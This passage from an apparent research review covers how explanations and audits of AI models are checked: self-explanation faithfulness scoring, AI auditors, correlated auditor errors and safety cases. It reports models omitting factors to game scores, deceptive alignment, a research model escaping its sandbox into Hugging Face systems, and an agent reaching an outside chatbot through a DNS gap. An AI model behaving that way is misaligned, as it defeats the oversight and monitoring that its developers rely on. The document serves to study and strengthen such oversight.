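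The real models responded strongly only when the researchers spelled out the payoffs. In one test, each model chose from a list of possible reports, each shown with its expected reward. The models nearly always chose silence under proportional auditing and honesty when checks did not depend on the report. But the researchers had told them to pick the highest reward shown, so this mainly shows that they can compare listed rewards. When they got only a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less. In a game with repeated rounds and feedback, proportional auditing led to somewhat more silence. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the models shift in that direction, not that they adopt a stable strategy.

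Current models are therefore unlikely to infer by themselves, while answering a question, that omitting factors can improve their score. Training is a greater concern, because a model trained on this score could learn to omit factors without reasoning about the audit rule.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, dealt with a related incentive. They inserted a word or a hint into a question, then rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer and for leaving it out if it had not. For example, a model may say that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report "to be helpful", but change its answer to "to take credit" if the question says Jordan "secretly" stayed late. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly". If such insertions changed the answer in only 10% of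 the examples, a model that never mentioned them would earn 90% of the possible reward. Cheah and colleagues therefore made sure half of the insertions in their data changed the answer.

In two small open models, training raised the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it from near zero to as much as 0.66. Part of the increase may not be better disclosure, because the researchers recorded which insertions mattered before training, and the models' decisions may have drifted towards those records. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, which lowers the risk of a false mention but gives a human reader less context. Another version of the training taught the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision, but they still didn't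 mention it in their explanations. A model can therefore detect an influence without disclosing it in its explanation.

### Factors that act together, and replacements that fail

Changing one factor at a time misses factors that matter only in combination. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has either a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the decision, so the program measures an influence of 0 for each, even though removing both would lead to a refusal. A model that correctly reports relying on the income would then score lower than one that reports relying on nothing.

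The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors have 1,023 combinations, and testing each one three times would take more than 3,000 answers. Mayne and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing real cases that can differ in two features at once, but their method measures how useful explanations are on average and does not verify a particular one.

The result also depends on how the program replaces a factor. Zhang and colleagues tried two other ways of writing the replacements. The average scores hardly changed, but the measured influences of individual factors changed noticeably. Merging BBQ's five factors into two groups raised the average score from 0.709 to 0.794, although the models' answers and ratings were the same.

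One of their cases shows how a poor replacement could make a reasonable report look false. In a BBQ question, Helen does badly on the maths part of an interview and John does well. The model answers that John is good at maths, and rates the influence of behaviour as 1.0 and identity as 0. The measured influences were the reverse, and the report scored only 0.14. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model hiding the influence of gender. But the passage says who did better, so if the program swapped the two names, the correct answer would change, and a changed answer would not be evidence of bias. A replacement that reversed the two performances should also have changed the answer, so the behaviour replacement may have failed.

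In another case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "Not provided in the text". The model had named only one of the ten paragraphs as important, but the program recorded a different answer whichever paragraph it altered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model was mistaken about what its answer depended on. However, only the wording may have changed. The program compared answers word for word after minor clean-up, so it would have counted "The text does not say" as a different answer. It also used a shorter prompt for the altered questions, which could have changed the wording by itself. A developer can detect such errors by first repeating the unaltered question with the shorter prompt and counting how often the program records a different answer.

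An outside auditor who cannot choose which questions to ask faces a harder problem. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) considered auditors who see only a sample of decisions and the explanation for each, for example because a group of loan applicants have pooled their decision letters. Each explanation describes how the model treats similar people, so to check it, the auditors need cases from several people it covers. Suppose an explanation covers only applicants who fall in the same half of the range as the recipient on each of 20 independent features. About one applicant in a million meets that condition, so 10,000 letters will probably contain nobody else to compare. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases needed grows as the explanations become more specific, and concluded that auditors of complex models need more access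 than such a sample provides.

### The difficulty of checking a guarantee

Some explanations make a stronger claim than a measured influence. A *sufficient* explanation names a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the values of the others, at least within a stated range. This deals with combinations, but makes checking harder in a way that computer scientists can describe exactly, by sorting problems into classes:

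- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- **NP** contains those where a "yes" has evidence that a program can check quickly, as a seating plan does. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) gives a similar informal definition.
- **coNP** contains those where a "no" has such evidence. The question "does this explanation hold in every case?" is often of this kind, because one counterexample settles it.
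- **Σ₂** (pronounced "sigma two") contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible response?" Showing somebody the right choice may not be enough, because they still have to test it against every response.

A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that no program can solve the complete problems of the last three classes quickly in every case, though nobody has proved this.

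Even checking an existing explanation can be difficult. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that, for a classifier written as a logical formula with yes-or-no features, checking takes time proportional to the number of features for some types of explanation and is coNP-complete for others.

Finding the smallest sufficient explanation of a neural network's decision is Σ₂-hard. It becomes much easier if the network simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature. The number of verification steps then grows at most in proportion to the number of features, though each step can itself be difficult. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the problem is still Σ₂-hard when the network adds up contributions from small groups of features, even if no group exceeds a fixed size. Features that act together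 therefore cause difficulty for exact methods as well as for Zhang and colleagues' trials. Refaeli and colleagues also found efficient methods for networks whose groups overlap little, and for a stricter kind of explanation that allows a feature to take different values in different groups. These stricter explanations are always sufficient, but they may name more features than necessary.

### Explanations that must survive further disclosure

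A lender often learns facts one at a time, and a later fact can overturn a decision that earlier ones justified. *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (Li, 2026) studies explanations that must still hold as more facts are disclosed. In one example, a bank approves a loan because the applicant has stable income and low debt, refuses it after learning of a recent default, and approves it again after verifying a guarantor.

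Suppose all four facts are true of an applicant and the bank may learn them in any order. "Stable income and low debt" explains an early approval, but the explanation is not robust, because learning of the default would overturn the approval. Adding the guarantor makes it robust, since the bank will then approve whether or not it learns of the default. These three facts are the smallest set that guarantees approval, and Li calls such a set a minimum robust core.

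With four facts, a program can test every possibility. But each fact still to come doubles the number of combinations, so 30 of them would give more than a billion. Li worked out how difficult the checks are when the program has a full list of the combinations at which a decision changes:

| Question | The full record leads to refusal | The full record leads to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of facts robust? | P | coNP-complete |
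| Is there a robust set of at most a given size? | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |

A robust refusal is easy to verify because the program only has to check that, for each listed reason for approval, the disclosed facts already include something that defeats it. A robust approval is harder to verify because the program has to rule out every combination of later facts that would defeat all the reasons for approval at once. Finding a small robust set for an approval is harder still, because the program also has to choose the set.

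These results describe the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. Li tested decision trees on credit, income and breast cancer data, reduced to at most 12 yes-or-no features so that a program could examine every combination. With 12 features, the median smallest robust set had 2 to 4 features, depending on the dataset, and none had more than 5. In cases that Li constructed to be difficult, the smallest set contained half the features. The experiments do not show which pattern larger models would follow. The list of combinations can also be exponentially longer than the model, so producing it may be impractical.

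The guarantee covers only the facts the auditor has listed as possible. If the bank later starts to consider a fraud warning, an approval that was robust may stop being robust, and the original check would not have revealed this.

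## Reports checked against records by programs and by AI auditors

Testing an explanation by changing the inputs takes many extra runs of the model. Comparing a report with a record that already exists, such as the original input, a results file or a log, takes less computation. Some of these comparisons need only a few lines of code. For others, developers use a second AI model as an auditor, much as OpenAI used a judge to score confessions.

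### Quoted evidence in an intrusion detector

The simplest way to check a report against a record is to see whether it quotes the record accurately. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to look for attacks in Modbus traffic, the messages that control equipment in power grids and factories. A program first reduces each message to six short tokens, which give its direction, function code, unit, length, timing and any error code. The model labels the message "normal" or "critical", with an accuracy of about 98% on two public datasets. In a second request, the same model receives the message and the label and has to copy out the tokens that support the label.

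All of the evidence that the model cited (100%) appeared verbatim in the message, so the model invented none of it. This does not show that the evidence influenced the decision, because the model chose the tokens afterward, when its task was to justify that decision. A model that always copied the first token would also score 100%.

To test whether the cited tokens influenced the model's decision, Kong and colleagues removed them and asked the model to decide again. The label changed in 73% of cases, so the cited tokens often mattered. Removal changed 95% of critical labels but only 44% of normal ones. One suspicious token can be enough to make a message critical, but a message is normal only if it contains none, so removing a few harmless tokens often makes no difference. Some labels may also have changed because removing tokens damaged the message. The model was instructed to treat malformed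 function codes as critical, and a message that has lost its function code may look malformed. Removing the same number of randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the 73% comes from this damage.

Keeping only the cited tokens preserved the decision in 96% of cases. The model was much worse at stating what would have changed its decision. For each message, it proposed replacing one token to reverse the label, for example function code 129 with function code 3, but this worked in only 23% of cases.

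### A fluent explanation that contradicted its evidence

Lenders can calculate how much each feature of an application raised or lowered the predicted risk, but few applicants could interpret the resulting list of numbers. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) used a language model to turn such numbers into prose. They trained a model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications to predict default, then calculated each feature's *attribution* with two standard methods, SHAP and LIME. An attribution is positive if the feature raised the predicted risk and negative if it lowered it. A program averaged the two methods' results and passed the four largest attributions to Phi-2, a small language model from 2023.

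In the case they audited, a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The predicted probability of default was 94%. The loan amount had an attribution of +0.33, about three times the next largest, but Phi-2's explanation did not mention it. The explanation listed the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture as reasons for the risk. Only home ownership had raised the predicted risk. The other three had lowered it, with attributions of −0.072 for the venture, −0.057 for income and −0.009 for age. A loan officer could easily have accepted the explanation, because it was fluent and gave the correct risk level.

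Pratama and Tseng describe three checks, each of which would have rejected this explanation:

- **Membership:** every feature in the text must be among those supplied to the language model. Age was not.
- **Direction:** the text must agree with the sign of each attribution. It was wrong about age, income and the venture.
- **Coverage:** the text must mention the feature with the largest attribution. It left out the loan amount.

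The checks need no further data, but a program first has to extract the claims from the prose. A phrase such as "high due to their age, income, and home ownership status" states a direction only indirectly. A developer could avoid this by asking the language model for a list of features and directions, checking the list, and generating the sentences from it. Pratama and Tseng recommend falling back on a fixed template when an explanation fails.

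One case shows that such failures happen, but not how often. Pratama and Tseng did not choose the case at random, and repeating it would add nothing because the system always writes the same text for the same applicant. They suggest checking several hundred explanations. If 300 randomly chosen explanations all passed, the failure rate would probably be below 1%. A newer language model might make fewer such mistakes.

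An explanation can pass all three checks and still mislead the applicant, because the checks treat the attributions as correct. SHAP and LIME had eight of their ten most important features overall in common, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. The attributions also gave an applicant's previous defaults almost no weight, ranking them sixteenth of 17 features, because the lender's loan grade already reflects them. An accurate summary of the attributions would therefore rarely mention previous defaults, even when they had lowered the applicant's grade.

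### Results that are wrong in every file

Comparing records with one another has the same weakness when they all contain the same error. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured this in CrossAudit, a system that runs fixed checks and then has an AI auditor read the work and list any problems, marking the serious ones as blockers. The auditor comes from a different company than the model that did the work. An item counts as flagged if the auditor finds a blocker in at least one of several independent readings.

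For the study of scientific results, Dong started with 74 working programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Dong packaged each one with its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a short report. Every number in the report had a note naming the file and the exact text it came from, so a program could trace it. Dong then made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 copies the files were inconsistent, for example because the report had two digits swapped. In the other 25, the log, the results file and the report all contained the same wrong number.

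| Packages | Flagged by the fixed checks | Flagged by the model auditor in four readings |
|---|---|---|
| 49 with files that disagreed | 49 | No independent figure, since the auditor saw the fixed checks' findings |
| 25 with the same wrong number in all three files | 0 | 23 |
| 74 correct | 0 | 12 |

The model auditor usually found the consistent errors by working out the result from the code. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Its reasoning was sound in 21 of the 23 cases, and in the other two it reached the right verdict through a wrong calculation. It also flagged 12 packages that were meant to be correct, but 8 of them contained a mistake Dong made in building them, such as a false sentence about where the inputs came from. The other 4 flags were the auditor's errors. Dong would have overestimated the number of false alarms without reading the flags.

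Rerunning the programs can also catch a consistent error. It exposed 70 of the 74 faults and missed the other four only because the results were so close to zero that the comparison ignored the difference. If the code and inputs are available, rerunning the code is probably a better check than a model auditor.

Dong's own project also had a consistent error. An AI agent ran the studies, and in one of them the auditor read the wrong program 384 times. The automatic checks did not detect the error because they tested only whether the program was the same under every condition, which it was. The agent discovered the mistake when it saw that a supposedly defective program gave the right answer.

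The two kinds of checker also found different faults in data. Dong took 280 small tables from physics and engineering, each with a description of its columns, and put a fault into half of them. A validator, a program with fixed rules based on the descriptions, flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables and no correct ones. The model auditor flagged 65 faulty tables and 4 correct ones. Together they flagged 112 of the faulty tables, or 80%. The auditor could notice a value that didn't fit the others in its row, such as an average atomic radius given as 1.6 picometres when it was really 1.6 ångströms, which is 100 times larger. But it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which some values of one column had been shuffled, because those faults show only when many rows are compared.

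### Defects found and correct work flagged

An auditor that flags everything will find every defect, so the share of defects it finds means little without the share of correct work it flags. Dong measured both on short general-purpose programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 that had passed a set of visible tests. A program counted as defective if it then failed a larger set of hidden tests, which the auditor never saw. The defects were therefore hard ones that ordinary testing had missed. The table gives the results for 110 defective and 150 correct programs.

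| Auditor | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Three models, twenty readings in total | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings, with one more instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% |

A single reading by GPT-5.6 Terra found only 10.7% of the defects. Further readings found about 1.7 more percentage points of the defects for each additional percentage point of correct programs they flagged. The extra instruction in the last row, to look for what the visible tests did not cover, raised the share of defects flagged more than adding two other models did, with about the same increase in correct programs flagged.

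Of the programs that passed the visible tests, 910 were correct and 110 defective, so at these percentages most of the auditor's flags would fall on correct programs. At the rates in the first row, it would flag 33 defective programs and about 146 correct ones, so fewer than one in five flagged programs would be defective. With the extra instruction, it would flag 67 defective programs and about 334 correct ones, and one in six flagged programs would be defective. The developer would find twice as many defects but have to examine more than twice as many programs.

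An auditor can also flag a defective program without identifying the defect. Dong kept the full text of one reading by GPT-5.6 Terra. In that reading, the model reported a problem in 9 of the 110 defective programs but described the actual failure in only 5 to 7 of those 9.

The wording of the task also affects how often an auditor flags code. In a separate study of scientific code, the auditor first received a whole research problem and a function that solved one step of it. It flagged 87.7% of the defective functions and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes objecting that the function did not solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the task to ask only for that step, the auditor flagged 72.8% of the same defective functions and 36.0% of the same correct ones.

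### Defects that the specification never ruled out

Three models, with twenty readings between them, failed to flag 57 of the 110 defective general-purpose programs. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these 57 cases, the written specification did not settle what the program should have done. Suppose a specification requires a program to return the most common word in a list, and two words are equally common. A program that returns the first may fail a hidden test that requires the second, although the specification allows either. An auditor that reads only the specification has no reason to flag the program because, as with formal proofs, it can check only against the written requirement.

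The figure of 44 is uncertain because no person rated the programs, one of the raters was the AI agent that ran the study, and most of the misses had been attributed to untested edge cases in an earlier classification that used different questions. An auditor can also still catch a defect when the specification is unclear. Of 68 defective programs whose specifications both raters considered unclear, 43 were flagged in at least one reading by one of six models, perhaps because the auditor guessed the intended behaviour or objected to something else.

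Dong also tried adding a rule to the specification. For 32 of the missed programs, a model was given the inputs that caused the failure, but not the correct outputs, and wrote a rule to fill the gap. The auditor had correctly diagnosed none of these programs before. With the new rules, it diagnosed all 9 programs whose rule was consistent with the hidden tests and none of the 23 whose rule contradicted them. This suggests that a clearer specification helps only if the clarification is right, but the evidence is weak because the nine successes came from five programming problems.

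### Looking for planted flaws in clinical models

An auditor that can query a model directly does not depend on written records. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, tested how well a language model can audit this way. They used data from about 11,700 patients in a large stroke trial to train eight models that predict death, or the combined outcome of death or dependency, within six months. They made three flawed copies of each model. One underestimated the risk of a particular group, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The first and third flaws changed the log-odds by 1, which is enough to lower a predicted risk from 50% to 27%.

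GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could submit invented patients and see the predictions, but had no access to the models' internals or to real patients. Liu and Yang did not tell it that they had planted flaws. They asked it to use a fixed format to report any problems, and named the three kinds they had planted.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. The three failures all concerned the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed a fairly weak effect, so Astra in effect missed one flaw of 24. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24. They knew exactly what it should look for, but Astra's instructions also named the kinds of flaw, so the test does not show how well Astra would find an unexpected one.

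Planted flaws can also be much easier to find than natural ones. When Dong put artificial defects into programs, the auditor flagged 90 of 92, compared with 33 of the 110 natural defects.

Astra reported far more problems than Liu and Yang had planted, an average of 10 for each flawed model and 17.3 for each clean one. A program could check 1,089 of these reports against the models, and 60% failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. To pass, a reported jump or group difference had to be at least 0.25 in the log-odds, enough to raise a 50% risk to 56%. Most of the failed reports described something real but smaller, typically a jump of about 0.15, or something that applied only to some patients. The other 164 failed reports, 15% of all those checked, described problems that the program could not find in the models.

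When Astra found the planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first, which would help a reader with little time. But it also listed problems in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, and the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of them. In 11 audits, the program could not find the first problem in the model. A reader who trusted the top of the list would often pursue a problem that does not exist.

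Liu and Yang propose that the language model suggest problems and a program check each one before a person reads it. For a reported jump in risk at age 71, the program compares the average prediction just below and just above 71. This requires only more queries, so there is no need to wait for patient outcomes. The program can make this comparison because the report gives the input, the value and the size of the jump. It could not easily test a vague warning about older patients.

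The same division of labour helped with claims about patients, although checking those did require outcomes. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. A program then kept only the 103 relationships that also held in the models' training data. Of these, 33% held in the later patients, about the same percentage as for relationships found by an ordinary statistical search.

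### Errors that auditors share

An AI auditor adds little if it misses the same faults as the system it audits. Suppose the system misses a fault with probability p, the auditor misses it with probability q, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the probability that both miss it as

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

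If each misses 20% of faults, both miss 4% when their errors are independent, 12% when the correlation is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1. Adding more auditors helps less than one might expect. A group of n auditors whose errors all have correlation ρ is worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand auditors are worth fewer than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges, which by the formula makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item.

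Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge based on Alibaba's Qwen and one based on Google's Gemma both got 124 claims wrong, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Their errors overlapped more than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

Shared training data may explain some of this, but systems can also fail together because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently by people from one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Some shared errors may also be faults in the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across vendors and across two kinds of AI judge, and lists unwritten grading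 conventions and disagreement among the human raters among the possible explanations.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that such errors leave no contradiction to find if they are internally consistent, so comparing the models' answers will not reveal them.

A second model can still find faults that the first one misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. Of those 85, Claude found 56, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both found 35. If their successes had been independent, they would both have found only about 24 of the errors, and together they would have found about 96. The mixed pair may also have done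 better simply because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, show that review by another company's model can make code worse. They gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5, and had each model review and correct both models' solutions without running them. The table gives the share of final programs that passed the tests.

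| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 that had failed and broke 13 that had passed. It did improve its own programs when it reviewed them. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability and the quality of the first draft seem to have mattered more than whether the two models came from different companies.

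In Dong's comparison, a difference in the auditors' strictness could easily be mistaken for an effect of their independence. Counting only blockers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company as the model that wrote the programs, flagged only 4 of the 110 defective programs, while GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 33, but Sonnet also flagged far fewer correct programs. When Dong counted every problem an auditor mentioned, the order reversed, with Sonnet flagging 59.1% of the defective programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, compared with 34.5% and 19.3% for Terra. The two models also ran with different settings, which made Sonnet's eight readings nearly identical, so the study cannot isolate the effect of using another company's model.

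The most favourable evidence for mixed groups comes from *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which models from OpenAI, Google and xAI looked for defects that the researchers had planted in a set of instructions for AI agents. Each company's model missed different defects, but together they found all of them. This was one small public test, so it gives little reason to expect the same result for defects that occur naturally.

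## Safety arguments and compliance files that a program can read

An auditor who receives only a program or a table has to guess where it might be wrong. In aviation, defence and some other industries, the developer often has to supply an argument that the system is safe, set out so that a reviewer can challenge each step. Engineers call this a *safety case*, or an *assurance case* if it concerns another property, such as fairness. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) describes how the practice spread. The British offshore industry adopted safety cases as a result of Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 requires them because vehicle electronics and supply chains have become so complex.

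*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases for the most advanced AI models. Many AI companies already have an organisation-wide safety policy, called a safety framework. A safety case assesses one system, so a company could use one to show how it followed that policy for a particular model.

### Claims, evidence, assumptions and defeaters

A safety case is a tree. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and evidence supports the smallest claims. The author also states the assumptions. Many engineers draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s, but a program can read it equally well as text. This is a small invented case for an AI model in training:

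```
C1  The model cannot cause harm outside the research network.
    Needs: C2 and C3

    C2  The model cannot reach the internet.
        Evidence E1:   attack test of the sandbox, 1 September
        Assumption A1: network settings unchanged since E1
        Defeater D1:   the model might send messages through
                       the name-lookup service (DNS). OPEN

    C3  If the model gets out, its job stops before it does harm.
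        Evidence E2:   drill, output stopped within 35 seconds
                       of the order
```

A *defeater* is a recorded reason why a step in the argument may fail. D1 is a reason to think claim C2 is false. Other defeaters concern the evidence. If the log of the attack test has gaps, E1 is unreliable. If the testers used a weaker model than the one now in training, E1 may be accurate but give little support for C2. Defeaters are needed because safety arguments are not proofs. Porter and colleagues quote a description of an assurance case as offering "defeasible reasons", meaning reasons that new information can overturn.

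A program can check the structure of this case in four ways:

- **Missing evidence.** Every claim at the bottom of the tree needs at least one piece of evidence. If somebody deletes E2, the program flags C3.
- **Circular support.** The program follows the links from each claim to whatever supports it, and flags the claim if it arrives back where it started. An author might argue that a monitor is reliable because nobody has found an unreported incident, and that there are no unreported incidents because the monitor would have found them.
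- **Expired assumptions.** The program compares the current network settings with a copy saved on 1 September. If they differ, A1 is false, and E1 no longer counts until somebody repeats the test.
- **Unanswered defeaters.** D1 is open, so C2 lacks support. C1 needs both C2 and C3, so it lacks support too.

The last result depends on the word "and" between C2 and C3. If the author had written "C2 or C3", treating the sandbox and the emergency stop as two separate barriers, C1 would still be supported with an open defeater against one of the two claims. The program applies whichever word the author wrote, so an engineer has to decide whether either barrier would be enough alone and whether one fault could disable both.

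The program also cannot check whether the evidence supports the claim, as E2 shows. The 35 seconds and the name-lookup problem both come from OpenAI. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was training on a search task used a gap in the DNS settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops such a job automatically when a monitor detects internet access. The time from an escape to the order also matters, but a drill that starts the clock at the order does not measure it. The program would still accept E2, because C3 has evidence, the link is not circular and nobody has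 recorded a defeater.

Counting defeaters can mislead as well. Eliminative argumentation measures confidence by the share of recorded defeaters that the author has answered. A careful team that records 20 and answers 18 then looks worse than a careless team that records one and answers it. If a company rewards a perfect score, its engineers have a reason to leave out their hardest doubts, which a program then cannot check.

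### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up between 2001 and 2005 with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot air duct.

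A few lines of code to count hazard labels could have caught one of the failures he described. When BAE Systems presented its part of the work as complete, about 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and about 30% "unclassified".

The ministry's team later settled the outstanding hazards and rated the risk of a fire from the duct as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave found that the team had no adequate basis for these ratings. A program that looked for open hazards would have reported a problem before the team settled them and none afterwards, although the aircraft was just as dangerous.

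Haddon-Cave traced the poor work to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Long service is evidence of safety, but only for the configuration that flew. The Nimrod entered service without in-flight refuelling equipment or the additional cooling system that the duct later supplied, so part of its record came from an aircraft with fewer fire hazards. If the authors had written "the fuel and hot-air systems have not changed" as an assumption, a program could have compared it with the list of modifications. They had little reason to write it down because they did not expect to find anything wrong.

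### Language models as reviewers

Structural checks cannot judge evidence, so some researchers have turned to language models, which can read the prose inside each box. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) asked language models to suggest defeaters for two existing assurance cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from damage and one for small drones. The models found defeaters that experts had already recorded and also proposed plausible new ones. Two cases are too few to establish how often a model would miss a serious flaw, and comparing its suggestions with the experts' list cannot reveal flaws that both missed.

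False objections are likely to be a burden too. Suppose a safety case has 50 steps, 5 of them faulty, and a model reviews them about as well as the better-instructed auditor in Dong's study reviewed code. It would flag 3 of the faulty steps and about 17 of the sound ones. Safety arguments may be easier or harder to review than code, so this is only an illustration. A team could still handle 20 objections by entering each one in the tree as an open defeater, because a program could then make sure somebody answered it.

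Answering these objections requires judgement that more testing may not replace. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which argues that AI developers should borrow more from established safety engineering, works through a safety argument about two hazards. One is that a model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model has different goals from its developers but behaves well while they are watching to avoid being found out. If a model tries to help with weapons in a test and fails, that is useful evidence about the first hazard. But developers would see good behaviour in a test whether or not the model was deceptive. A language model could easily raise this objection, and a program could record it as a defeater, but more tests of the same kind would not answer it.

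Porter and colleagues reject automating their template for arguing that an AI system is ethically acceptable. They illustrate the template with a driverless taxi service in a city centre. Their standard is that nobody affected could reasonably object to the service, which involves asking who benefits, who bears the remaining risk and whether the distribution is fair. They write that the template is neither an algorithm for a computer nor a form for people to fill in mechanically. A program could confirm that the operator had attached a survey of cyclists, but it could not judge whether the cyclists' objections were reasonable.

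### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI began to describe safety cases for its own training runs in the autumn of 2026, after one of its research models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

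OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or cancel the release. The safety argument also changes between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model's alignment to prevent harm. Staff then use the model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. A claim that the model cannot reach the internet would then be false, so the argument has to depend more on alignment tests, automatic filters and monitoring.

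At OpenAI, programs produce much of the evidence for a safety case. They monitor all of the frontier models' output during research and internal use, and stop jobs that breach the isolation. OpenAI's strongest models also work in groups to look for a way out of the sandbox. When employees use Codex, an automatic reviewer sends risky actions back to them. None of these programs decides whether the whole safety case is good enough, and OpenAI has not described one that does or said what share of the review is automatic. As 日本時事新聞 describes the process, an internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them.

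### Computing compliance with the EU AI Act

A legal rule can be easier to automate than a safety argument, because legislators have already decided which facts matter. In *Compliance Cards*, Marino and colleagues (2024) designed a system that predicts whether an AI product complies with the European Union's AI Act. They designed it because companies now build products from other companies' datasets and models, so the facts that determine compliance are scattered among several suppliers. Each supplier fills in a card with structured answers about its dataset or model, the company building the product fills in a card about the project, and an algorithm reads all the cards together.

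Suppose a bank builds a lending system from its own repayment records and a dataset that it bought. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for possible biases. A simplified version of the rule might be:

```
high_risk = project.assesses_creditworthiness
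            and not project.only_detects_fraud

if high_risk:
    for card in data_cards:
        if not card.examined_for_bias:
            report("Article 10: not compliant", card.name)
```

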